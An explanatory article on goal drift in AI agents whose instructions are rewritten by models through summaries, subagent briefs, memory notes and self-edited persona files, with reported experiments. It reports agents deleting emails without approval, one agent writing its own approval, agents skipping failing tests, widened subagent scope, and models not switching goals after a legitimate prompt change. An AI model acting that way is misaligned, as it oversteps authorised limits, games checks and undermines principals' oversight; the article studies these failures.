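# Goal drift in AI agents whose instructions are partly written by other models

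## Which of an agent's instructions do models write, and what is goal drift?

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as files, search, email or a command line. Its principal is the person or organisation whose wishes it is meant to carry out. Goal drift is an unauthorised change, over time or across rewrites, in what an agent pursues or in the limits it keeps. Agents increasingly act on text that models wrote or edited, such as summaries of their own earlier work, task descriptions from other agents, notes from past sessions, and descriptions of their own character. Any of these texts may preserve the principal's wishes or lose part of them, so they are one route by which goals can drift.

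### What an agent works from

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a program that pairs a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. On each turn, the program sends a request to the model, which answers with text or a tool call, such as a command to open a file. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. Engineers call the program around the model the harness.

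Each new task begins with a fresh context, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues explain in *SemaClaw* (2026), so nothing carries over from the previous task automatically. The context is all the text a model has as input at one moment, including its instructions, the conversation and the results of its tools. The model's behavior at each step depends on its training and on that text. If a user said on Monday never to touch the payment code, and nothing in Tuesday's context records that instruction, it can't affect what the agent does on Tuesday.

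The principal's words can be a very small part of what the model sees. Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In one request from Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the text. This was partly because the researchers typed only one short test sentence, but most of the rest was tool definitions, facts such as the date, and instructions, all added by the harness. Some of those instructions were in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation and usually has more authority than what follows. The messages after it have labels such as "user" or "assistant", which show on whose behalf a message is sent. They do not reliably show who wrote it, because harnesses also put their own text into user messages.

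A vendor ships that material with each release. Other instructions come into being while the agent is at work or between its sessions, and a model composes or edits them. These are model-written instructions, and an invented example helps to follow what can happen to them. A developer types three sentences to a coding agent:

> Fix the login bug. Edit nothing outside the auth folder. Show me the change before you merge it.

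The auth folder holds the code that checks who a user is, and merging makes a change part of the project's shared code. "Fix the login bug" is the aim. The other two sentences are constraints, which govern how the agent may do the task and what it must leave alone. One limits the scope of the work, and the other leaves a decision to the developer.

### Four places where a model writes the instructions

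**Summaries of earlier work.** The login bug may take hours to trace, and the conversation may exceed the model's context limit. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts that limit at 100,000 to a million tokens (word fragments) for current frontier models, or very roughly 150 to 2,500 pages, and notes that reasoning gets worse well before a model reaches it. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes, so that work can continue. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use compaction near the limit, as do LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building agents.

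In the service that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns. In the default prompt, Anthropic warns the model that the raw history "may not be accessible" afterwards and asks it to include anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The agent therefore writes the summary for its own later use, and afterwards it can see the developer's three sentences only if the summary repeats them or the application has kept the original messages. Anthropic offers a setting that keeps recent turns word for word, but in a long session those turns don't include a limit that the developer set at the start.

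People cannot always check the result either. OpenAI returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary and calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer could not read it to check whether it still mentioned the auth folder.

**Task descriptions for subagents.** An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task and writes instructions for other agents, called subagents, which usually start with a fresh context. The programmer Simon Willison writes that a coding agent using a subagent dispatches "a fresh copy of itself" with a fresh prompt. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code does not see the user's conversation or the files that Claude has already read. It works from a message in which Claude summarises the task. Even when the user picks the subagent by name, the user's message goes to Claude, which writes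 the subagent's prompt.

For the login bug, Claude might plausibly write:

> Users cannot log in. Find the cause and fix it in the auth code and any related files. Run the tests, then merge the fix.

The brief is clear and keeps the developer's aim, but it widens the scope from one folder to "any related files" and drops the approval step. The wider scope looks like sensible help, since login faults often have causes elsewhere. "Show me the change" was awkward to pass on because the subagent reports to Claude, not to the developer. An orchestrator that meant to handle the approval step itself could have written "do not merge; report back", and the developer could still have approved the change before it was merged.

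The subagent cannot compare the brief with the original. In its guide for programmers who build on the same harness, Anthropic states that the parent passes only the prompt to an ordinary subagent, and advises including any decisions the subagent needs in that prompt. There are two partial safeguards. Most subagents also load CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions, so a rule about the auth folder would reach them if the developer had put it in that file. Two built-in research subagents, Explore and Plan, skip the file, but neither can edit anything. The other safeguard is the "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, including any of the developer's words still in it.

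In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which all work passes through such briefs. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish; it cannot edit files or run commands. For each subtask, it specifies an instruction, a selection of context, a set of tools and the model to use. The subagent works from the instruction and selected context alone, so the principal's sentence reaches it only if the orchestrator copies it into one of them.

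A subagent can also delegate to subagents of its own. Claude Code allows this up to five levels below the main conversation, a limit Anthropic set in July 2026. Each agent describes the task to the next, so an agent on the fifth level works from a description that has been rewritten several times. A handoff is any point where a model's text becomes instructions for another model or for itself later. Reports pass back up through the same levels. A subagent returns only its final message to its parent, which may summarise it again for the user. Unless the developer inspects the changed files, they will learn of an edit outside the auth folder only if every report on the way up mentions it.

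**Stored memories and lessons.** Because sessions start empty, harnesses keep notes on disk. Claude Code has two kinds, which Anthropic distinguishes by author. The user writes CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes "auto memory" notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. According to an April 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory notes go into every session. Claude can also draft CLAUDE.md, since the /init command has it write a version from the code it finds, for the user to refine.

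Later sessions of the agent and most of its subagents see the note without the conversation behind it. For example, the developer might review the login fix and reply, "Fine, merge this one." Claude could record that as "User is happy for login fixes to be merged." A session a month later would then find a general permission, although the developer approved only one merge. The developer can open the notes and correct them, but has to think to check. Anthropic also cautions that Claude treats both kinds of file as context, not as enforced rules, so even an accurate note about the auth folder can influence Claude but can't guarantee that Claude will follow it.

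**Personas and system prompts.** OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people connect to their messages, calendars and files. It keeps the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md. The starting text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent "This file is yours to evolve" and asks it to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* explains that the harness inserts the file into normal sessions, "so it has real weight", and lists boundaries alongside tone and humour among the file's contents. One line of the template reads "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for", which is an approval step much like the developer's. An agent allowed to revise its persona can therefore revise some of its own limits.

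Models write system prompts for other agents too. A Claude Code user can describe a subagent in a few sentences and have Claude write its definition, including the system prompt. Anthropic's walkthrough then has the user review the file. In one version of Ruan and colleagues' system, a model studies the records of past runs, along with their success and cost, and proposes edits to the orchestrator's own instruction. The next round starts from the edited version. In all these cases, a person who kept the earlier text could compare it with the current wording, but the agent sees the current wording and may have no sign that it was ever different.

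### How common this is

Delegation is the easiest of the four to count. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public code repositories. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, so model-written task descriptions were routine in this group. The developers had all opted in to public logging, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters, so the figure may not hold for coding agents in general, let alone for agents in offices or homes. An agent that has lost track of a limit could ask the user about it, but Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. That rate alone does not show that it asked too seldom, because many turns need no clarification.

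At the upper end, Anthropic offers a tool for runs that coordinate dozens to hundreds of agents. For persona files, the only indication of scale is indirect. Zhu and colleagues report that hundreds of thousands of people connected OpenClaw to their accounts within weeks of its release, but this figure does not show how many of those agents have since rewritten their SOUL.md.

### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In their example, which is close to the login bug, a coding agent is told to modify specific files, keeps to them at first, and gradually starts changing files in forbidden directories. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use the term for when an agent's behaviour diverges from what its system prompt specifies. Both definitions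 concern behaviour. Arike and colleagues explicitly make no claims about a model's internal states, so "goal" need only mean what the agent's actions appear to serve.

These definitions work well for an agent whose original instruction is still in its context, but less well once a model has rewritten that instruction. Suppose the subagent with the brief above edits a file outside the auth folder, runs the tests and merges. It has done exactly what its prompt specified, so it has not drifted by that standard, but it has broken both of the developer's constraints. To cover such cases, a definition has to measure drift from the principal's wishes, wherever in the chain the change occurred. It also needs the word "unauthorised", because a principal can legitimately change the task, for example when a developer adds "go ahead, edit the session code too".

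The login case also shows why the definition mentions limits as well as aims. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the loss of limits constraint drift. In one of their examples, "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files". They reserve the term for constraints that matter to safety, and they separate it from failures that start with a flawed objective. In constraint drift, someone stated the right rule but the system failed to keep it in force. They consider a rule in force when it is available at the moment of action, it is tied to the authority under which the agent acts, the system can check it against what the action would do, and someone can reconstruct afterwards why the action was allowed. A test that checked only whether users can log in again would not detect the lost limit, because the developer's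 aim was preserved and the fix itself may be excellent.

Retention is whether an instruction's meaning is still present in the text after a rewrite. Compliance is a separate measurement of whether the agent's behaviour still obeys the instruction. The brief for the subagent fails on retention, but the subagent might happen to find the fault inside the auth folder and touch nothing else, thereby complying with a limit it never saw. Conversely, a summary can repeat all three of the developer's sentences and the agent can still merge without asking.

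Provenance, a record of who wrote each piece of text and on whose authority, would help an agent notice a bad rewrite. The subagent's brief has no such record, so the subagent can't tell from the wording whether the developer decided on "Then merge the fix" or the orchestrator added it.

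## When does a rewritten instruction count as drift?

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people usually delegate in short requests that leave the method open, so the agent has to interpret the task and plan the work itself. An orchestrator that only copied out the developer's three sentences about the login bug would often delegate poorly, because the subagent also needs to know which error users see, where the code is and how to run the tests. A useful brief therefore differs from the original request, so a difference in wording alone doesn't count as drift.

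A rewrite counts as drift when all of these hold:

- It changes which actions the agent must take or may take.
- The principal did not authorise the change.
- The principal's request, read in its setting, did not already imply the change.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "side constraint" as a user's instruction whose removal leaves the main goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable or preferred. It applies until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. The test here builds on this idea but covers aims as well as constraints, and additions as well as removals.

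### Five rewrites of one request

The developer asked the agent to fix the login bug, edit nothing outside the auth folder, and show the change before merging it. Here are five invented briefs an orchestrator might write from that request.

| Brief | Effect on what the agent must or may do | Drift? |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless detail.** "Login fails when a session has expired. Find the cause in the auth folder and fix it there. Run the login tests. Do not merge; return the change for the developer to review." | Adds only steps that the request implied | No |
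| **Lost limit.** "Fix the login bug. Do not merge; return the change for review." | Allows edits anywhere in the project | Yes |
| **Added assumption.** "Fix the login bug in the auth folder. Keep the session format, because the old mobile app needs it. Do not merge; return the change for review." | Rules out a repair that the developer had left open | Only if the request did not imply it |
| **Means in place of the aim.** "Make the login tests pass. Edit only the auth folder. Do not merge; return the change for review." | Accepts any change that makes the tests pass, even if the bug remains | Yes |
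| **Stale aim.** "Fix the login bug in the auth folder. Do not merge; return the change for review." The developer has since written, "Leave the bug for now, just tell me what causes it." | Requires a repair that the developer has called off | Yes |

Whether the instruction about the mobile app counts as drift depends on facts outside the brief. If the project's documentation lists the old app as supported, the developer would expect any fix to keep it working. If the orchestrator only guessed that the app was supported, it may have ruled out the best fix. Drift can make an agent too cautious as well as too free. An orchestrator could reduce this risk by labelling the instruction as its own assumption and asking the subagent to check it.

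Passing tests is an instrumental goal, one that only serves the real objective, such as a working login. Menon and colleagues warn that agents may mistake an instrumental goal for the objective itself. Mittal and colleagues give the example of a user on a forum for the coding tool Cursor who reported that an agent, when asked to make failing tests pass, marked them to be skipped. The user had named passing tests as the target, so the wording of the instruction had not drifted. It would have drifted if the user had asked for a working login and an orchestrator had turned that into passing tests.

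The stale brief matches the developer's first message almost perfectly, so it would pass a check against that message alone. The check should instead compare the brief with what the principal has asked for by the time the agent acts. If the orchestrator sent the brief before the developer changed their mind, the brief was accurate when written, and the failure was that nobody passed on the update.

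Models have some trouble with changes of plan even when they can see every message. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned single-message benchmark tasks into conversations in which a simulated user revealed details gradually, revised them, or switched from one task to a related one. Each conversation ended at the original task, so the benchmark's own checker could grade the final answer. On school maths problems, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 scored 99% with a single complete message, 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches of task. On database queries, restating the user's full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message.

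These scores suggest that a simple revision is fairly easy for a model to follow while it remains in context, and that a new task built on parts of an old one is harder. They measure something narrower than drift, because no model rewrote the user's messages and a wrong answer does not show that the model was pursuing the old request.

### Retention and compliance

The test for drift applies to the instruction text, and the agent's later behaviour is a separate question. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the text and the behaviour can differ. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest deletions, with the constraint "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, a model summarised it, and a scripted user prompted the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

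The agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary included the constraint in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the summary left the constraint out. In the other 47, it still complied with the constraint, although it could no longer see it.

Wang and colleagues also reran the sessions with the constraint restated in the user's first message after the summary. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Losing the constraint clearly mattered in this experiment, but restoring it did not prevent every deletion. The researchers used only 20 summaries and continued each five times, so the exact rates are less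 certain than they would be with 100 different summaries.

An agent may also comply out of habit. A model that normally uses metric units will appear to obey "use metric" whether or not it has seen the instruction. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues gave a model a request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. They then calculated what they call effective retention:

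effective retention = (*after summary* − *never told*) / (*told again* − *never told*)

Each term is the share of cases in which the model picked the compliant response. "Never told" uses the full history without the constraint, and "told again" adds the constraint after the summary, just before the question. Suppose the rates are 60% when never told, 70% after a summary and 90% when told again. The summary has then preserved only a third of the constraint's effect, even though the model still complied in most cases.

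Without that correction, compliance can look high even when almost every constraint has been removed. In a test with 126 constraints from real software issues, the text compressor LLMLingua-2 kept only one (0.8%). The model still chose the compliant response 80.2% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and the agents had done the earlier work with the constraints in view, so that work may still have contained traces of them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not calculate a "never told" rate for this set.

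The link between retention and compliance was weaker in ordinary coding work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract 269 constraints from 44 of the real sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues. Among the constraints that became relevant again after a summary, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). That difference could easily be due to chance. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again, whereas the inbox constraint was relevant to every email.

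Agents also break rules that are in full view. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, with rules against copying the original or going online. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 12 runs on the two main tasks, 10 of them before any summary had been written. A count of violations will therefore include many that no rewrite caused. Counting lost instructions instead would also overstate the harm from rewrites, because many of those losses do no harm.

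### Related failures and "constraint drift"

Three better-known failures can look like drift. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, whereas drift needs no attacker. In specification gaming, the objective stays the same, but the agent satisfies its letter while defeating its purpose, as it did when it skipped the tests. In goal misgeneralisation, training leaves a model with a different goal from the one its developers intended, and the difference shows when circumstances change. That fault is present before the agent is given a task, while the drift discussed here begins during the work. These failures can also combine with drift. For example, a brief that changes the goal from a working login to passing tests is easy to game.

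Li and colleagues divide constraint drift, in which a safety constraint loses its "operational force", into five modes according to where the loss occurs. In memory drift, a summary or stored note omits a constraint or makes it imprecise. In authority drift, permissions widen during delegation, so that permission to inspect a system becomes permission to edit its live settings. In information-flow drift, sensitive content enters a message, memory or tool call where it does not belong, such as a secret access key in a note between agents. In accountability drift, the log of an action lacks evidence that anyone authorised it. In utility-induced drift, a system appears more successful because it has weakened a constraint, for example by deleting a failing test before reporting that the work is done.

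The modes can overlap, and Li and colleagues do not offer them as a complete list. They help investigators locate a failure. If the login subagent edits the payment code, a summary may have lost the folder limit, an orchestrator may have widened it, or the subagent may have had the limit and ignored it to get the job done. The last case would not count as drift in a rewrite, because the subagent disobeyed an intact instruction. Accountability drift can occur even when the action was allowed. Li and colleagues' account leaves out a changed aim that threatens no safety constraint, such as a brief to redesign the login page instead of repairing it.

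The position paper re-analyzes 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. Private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs and into messages between agents in 68.8%, which supports the paper's argument that checking only the final answer misses much of what goes wrong. The paper does not measure how often the five modes occur, and the re-analysis does not show how often an agent received a privacy rule and then lost it in a rewrite.

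### Is the original intent definite enough to preserve?

The instruction "Fix the login bug" leaves open whether the agent may upgrade a software library, and the developer may never have considered that question. If the principal had no definite wish, a rewrite cannot have changed it. Li and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that "be careful with this data" is a different kind of instruction from an access rule. They would require a precise form only where a constraint decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and would leave other cases to written policy or human judgement.

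Users' complaints suggest that many of their expectations are clear enough for other people to recognise when an agent violates them. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a model to find reports of agents handling a delegated task in ways the user did not expect, excluding cases where the agent lacked the ability. The remaining 4,367 posts described 6,623 failures. In 13.0% of these, the agent broke an explicit instruction about how to work, such as "ask before editing". In another 11.5%, it departed from the expected procedure, including plans it had proposed itself, and in 7.5% it went beyond the scope of the task. Two researchers independently labelled 95 posts and reached substantial agreement, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

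The study can't show how much of this was drift. It is rarely clear from a post whether a summary left out the instruction or the agent ignored it, and recognising a breach afterwards is easier than stating the limit beforehand. The percentages are also shares of reported failures, not rates of failure. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had met most often differed from those most often reported on Reddit. Only 0.6% of the reported failures involved an agent delegating beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by giving a subagent too much access. But survey participants rated this among the more serious failures and among the harder ones to notice, so users may miss many cases.

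Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints, about six per session, each specific enough for an agent to obey or break. Users therefore had many specific intentions that could be lost in rewriting. The count does not show what share of users' wishes were this specific, because the method deliberately left out vague goals.

Some limits, however, are never written down. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. One was to draft and send an email to a professor. The agent sent it without showing a preview, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts the quality of the work but would not have authorised the action.

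One student had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to pause first. The student would have had the same complaint if the agent had received the request word for word. Preserving instructions more faithfully cannot help with a limit that the principal never expressed, although the agent could have discovered it by asking. The objection from vagueness is right about such cases, but it doesn't apply when a brief drops an explicit limit such as "edit nothing outside the auth folder".

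### Resisting drift and accepting correction

Menon and colleagues write that agents more robust to drift "may also lack corrigibility", meaning willingness to accept correction, so they might hold to a goal even when their principal wants to change it. The test addresses this concern by counting only unauthorised changes as drift. An agent that keeps fixing the bug after the developer has called off the repair has failed to preserve the developer's intent, even though it is following the first message.

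An agent can in principle both resist drift and accept correction, but Menon and colleagues' experiments suggest that models do not always manage both. They had models run a simulated investment fund with the goal of maximising profit, while messages in the simulation pushed the models towards lower emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. In a separate test, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited its system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering mostly succeeded.

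Steadiness under pressure therefore did not predict whether a model would accept a legitimate change. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that failed had missed the edit, since no new message announced it, or had noticed it and continued as before. To do better, an agent has to recognise both that an instruction has changed and that the person or system changing it has the authority to do so.

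Menon and colleagues also argue that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long contexts currently limits the risk from deception and manipulation. Greater persistence would make an agent more dangerous if it had a harmful goal and did not accept its principal's authority. Distinguishing authorised from unauthorised change does not remove this worry.

If an agent does accept that authority, the practical difficulty is keeping its instructions current. Restoring the developer's first message after every summary would bring back the folder limit if the summary had dropped it, but it would also bring back the cancelled repair unless the developer's later messages were stored too.

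## Why does a goal change when it is rewritten many times?

When several models rewrite a developer's request in turn before it reaches a subagent, the last version can differ greatly from the original, even if each rewrite is careful and changes little. A model may leave out a limit, reword the task so that it resembles a more typical request of its kind, or add a requirement that sounds useful but that nobody asked for.

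### Small losses multiply

Assume that each rewrite keeps a constraint with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier rewrites, and that nothing restores the constraint once it has gone. Then:

survival after *n* rewrites = *p*ⁿ

If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a constraint, the constraint has a 59% chance of surviving five rewrites and a 35% chance of surviving ten. A request with three such constraints would keep all of them through ten rewrites only 4% of the time. If the chance per rewrite is 99%, a single constraint survives ten rewrites 90% of the time, so a modest improvement in each rewrite makes a large difference over a long chain.

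Some constraints are more fragile than others. Suppose half of them always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.8. On average, 90% survive the first rewrite, as before, but 55% survive ten, because losses slow once most of the fragile constraints are gone. Compounding the loss from one rewrite can therefore overestimate the loss from many.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested chains of six rewrites. Each chain began with a brief containing twelve invented facts, including names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Each model received only the previous message and was told to reissue the complete brief. Zeng used five formats, ranging from free prose to JSON, a structured format with fixed labels. After six rewrites by DeepSeek-v4-flash, a grader could still recover at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. In the worst format, a list of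 labels and values, all of the loss came in the first rewrite, when the model converted the prose into that format. If every rewrite had lost the same share of facts as the first, 85% would have remained after six.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts after six rewrites, depending on the format. In prose, with an instruction to convey every fact, it kept 96% after one rewrite and 82% after six, close to the 79% that the formula predicts. In JSON it lost 20% in the first rewrite but still had about 75% after six, where the formula predicts 26%. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about long chains, but the loss from one rewrite is not enough to predict the losses from later ones.

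Strong models can evidently pass on a list of facts almost intact when that is their main job. Compaction and delegation are harder because the writer has to shorten, select or plan. Zeng contrasts the result with an experiment in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), where accuracy on a delegated task fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng argues that such collapses happen only when the model is weak or the stages transform the content instead of copying it.

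### Why a later writer cannot recover what is missing

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why losses tend to be permanent. Let *X* be the principal's request, *M*₁ a model's rewrite of it, and *M*₂ a second rewrite by a model that sees only *M*₁. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *M*) measures how much a message *M* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The inequality is:

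*I*(*X*; *M*₂) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*₁)

The inequality means that a writer who has not seen the request cannot add information about it by rewriting a message. The two sides are equal if the second rewrite keeps everything *M*₁ contained about the request, as an exact copy would. A later rewrite therefore cannot recover what an earlier one lost, though it need not lose anything more.

A later writer can still restore a lost instruction by chance. Suppose the first rewrite dropped "Show me the change before you merge it", and the next model adds an approval step because it adds one to every brief. The brief now matches the developer's wish, but the added step gives no information about what this developer wanted, because the model would have added it even if the developer had asked for an automatic merge.

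The inequality applies only while later writers depend entirely on the previous message. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out both cases for systems in which models work in several steps. If a later step also receives some material *A* with direct access to the original, then:

*I*(*X*; *M*₁, *A*) ≥ *I*(*X*; *M*₁)

The left side is strictly larger whenever *A* contains something about the request that *M*₁ lacked. This is the case for a forked subagent that has a copy of the conversation, and for a subagent that loads a project file where the developer wrote down the folder limit. Either subagent can recover a limit that the brief left out, though it may not use it.

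Ao and colleagues divide a planner's risk of error into a part caused by poor use of the information it has and a part that would remain even if it used that information perfectly. Reviewing the same reports can reduce only the first part. To reduce the second, the planner needs to go back to the sources. Similarly, a reviewer who has only the subagent's brief can check the fix against it carefully without discovering that the developer had ruled out edits elsewhere.

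In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a model to see the original problem again at later stages of a task. They split the solving of maths problems into four stages, each a separate call to the same model. When every stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output, Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, solved 15.0% of the problems. When those stages also saw the original problem, it solved 55.5%, compared with 79.5% when it did everything in one call. Extra text alone did not help, since none of the three models tested on another set of problems improved when the researchers blanked out almost every word of the original.

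Showing the original problem again helped most after an earlier stage had lost information. In one pipeline, the second stage condensed the problem before passing it on. Showing the original to that stage lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.5 points, while showing it to the stage that received the condensed version raised accuracy by 23.5 points. All seven models in this test did better when the later stage saw the original. By analogy, if an orchestrator tends to shorten requests, the subagent that acts on the brief would benefit more from seeing the developer's words than the orchestrator would from rereading them.

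The instruction to the writer also mattered. When a stage that had to list a problem's quantities was also told to keep "every relationship stated between them", Gemma gained 7.0 points from rereading instead of 36.5, because less information had been lost. Bu and colleagues graded only the final answers to maths problems, which is narrower than measuring goal drift.

### A pull towards what the writer expects

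A writer who receives an ambiguous message has to interpret it, and the interpretation depends partly on what the writer already believes. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes how languages change through a chain of such interpretations, as each generation learns from the last. In iterated learning, a learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about the underlying language, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner.

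The learners in Griffiths and Kalish's analysis follow Bayes' rule. Each starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It then combines the prior with how well each hypothesis explains the data to get its posterior. Griffiths and Kalish considered the case where all learners share a prior and each picks its hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior. They proved that after enough generations, the chance that a learner holds a hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

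In an invented example, a principal wants an agent only to suggest deletions from an inbox. For a request about clearing an inbox, the models in the chain assign a prior probability of 0.9 to "delete" and 0.1 to "only suggest deletions". Each message conveys its writer's reading 95% of the time and the other reading 5% of the time.

A reader who receives "only suggest" weighs 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for that reading against 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for "delete". It therefore believes "only suggest" with probability 0.095 / 0.140, or 0.68. If the message reads "delete", that probability is only 0.006. The true reading survives the first step with probability 0.95 × 0.679 + 0.05 × 0.006 = 0.645. Once a writer believes "delete", the chance that the next reader returns to "only suggest" is just 0.039. Over *n* steps these chances combine to give:

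survival after *n* steps = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.605ⁿ

The first row of the table uses this formula. The others change one assumption each.

| How the readers behave | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random from the posterior, messages 95% right | 64.5% | 30.0% | 17.3% | 10.6% | 10% |
| Pick at random from the posterior, messages 99% right | 90.8% | 75.0% | 62.3% | 40.4% | 10% |
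| Always pick the likelier reading, messages 95% right | 95.0% | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.4% | 50% |

More accurate messages slow the drift but do not change where it ends. Survival does not fall to zero, as it would under simple loss, because a limit that models follow by default tends to come back after a writer drops it. An instruction to run the tests should therefore last longer than an instruction to stay inside one folder, even if the developer cares more about the folder. The "never told" rate in the formula for effective retention measures how often models comply with an instruction they have not seen.

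Griffiths and Kalish found that when readers always pick the more likely reading, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between them. In the inbox case, a correct message is just strong enough to outweigh the prior, so each reader accepts the message it gets, and the goal changes only when a message is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. If the prior for the limit were 0.04 instead of 0.1, "delete" would remain the more likely reading even after a correct message, and the first reader would drop the limit.

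These assumptions don't always hold for language models. A model can copy a sentence word for word without interpreting it, and a goal that is copied perfectly at every step does not change. Different models, or the same model with different prompts, may have different priors. An agent may also find more evidence of what the principal wants in files or emails.

It is also doubtful that models make choices the way the convergence proof requires. The proof assumes that a model decides by random draws, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that do this from models that decide deterministically. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses iterated learning chains to estimate what models expect, but cautions that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

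The pull may not require ideal learners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which non-Bayesian learners showed similar dynamics, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction was enough. It also cites an experiment in which each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the chains started with, they settled on an upward-sloping straight line within one to four generations. These findings make it plausible that agents' goals would drift towards common expectations, but the rates in the table are only illustrative.

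### Telephone games with language models

Researchers have tested for such a pull with the telephone game, in which each player passes on a message from the player before. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts, and the task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers ran five chains for every combination of model, task and starting text, 1,800 in all, and measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at each step.

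They looked for attractors, which are values that a chain approaches from many starting points. To find one, they fitted a straight line relating a property's final value to its initial value. If the slope is 0.2, for example, two texts that start ten points apart end two points apart, and the attractor has a strength of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it.

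This suggests that an orchestrator free to write whatever brief it finds useful may drift more than one that has to restate the request. But Perez and colleagues measured style and tone, and a brief can keep the style and tone of a request while dropping one of its limits. Their results also show why testing only one rewrite may be misleading. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic.

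Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested whether facts stay accurate through repeated translation. They had models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the claims in each version against the original. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver whose load wrote off a passing car became one about a small car that received compensation after a rock hit it.

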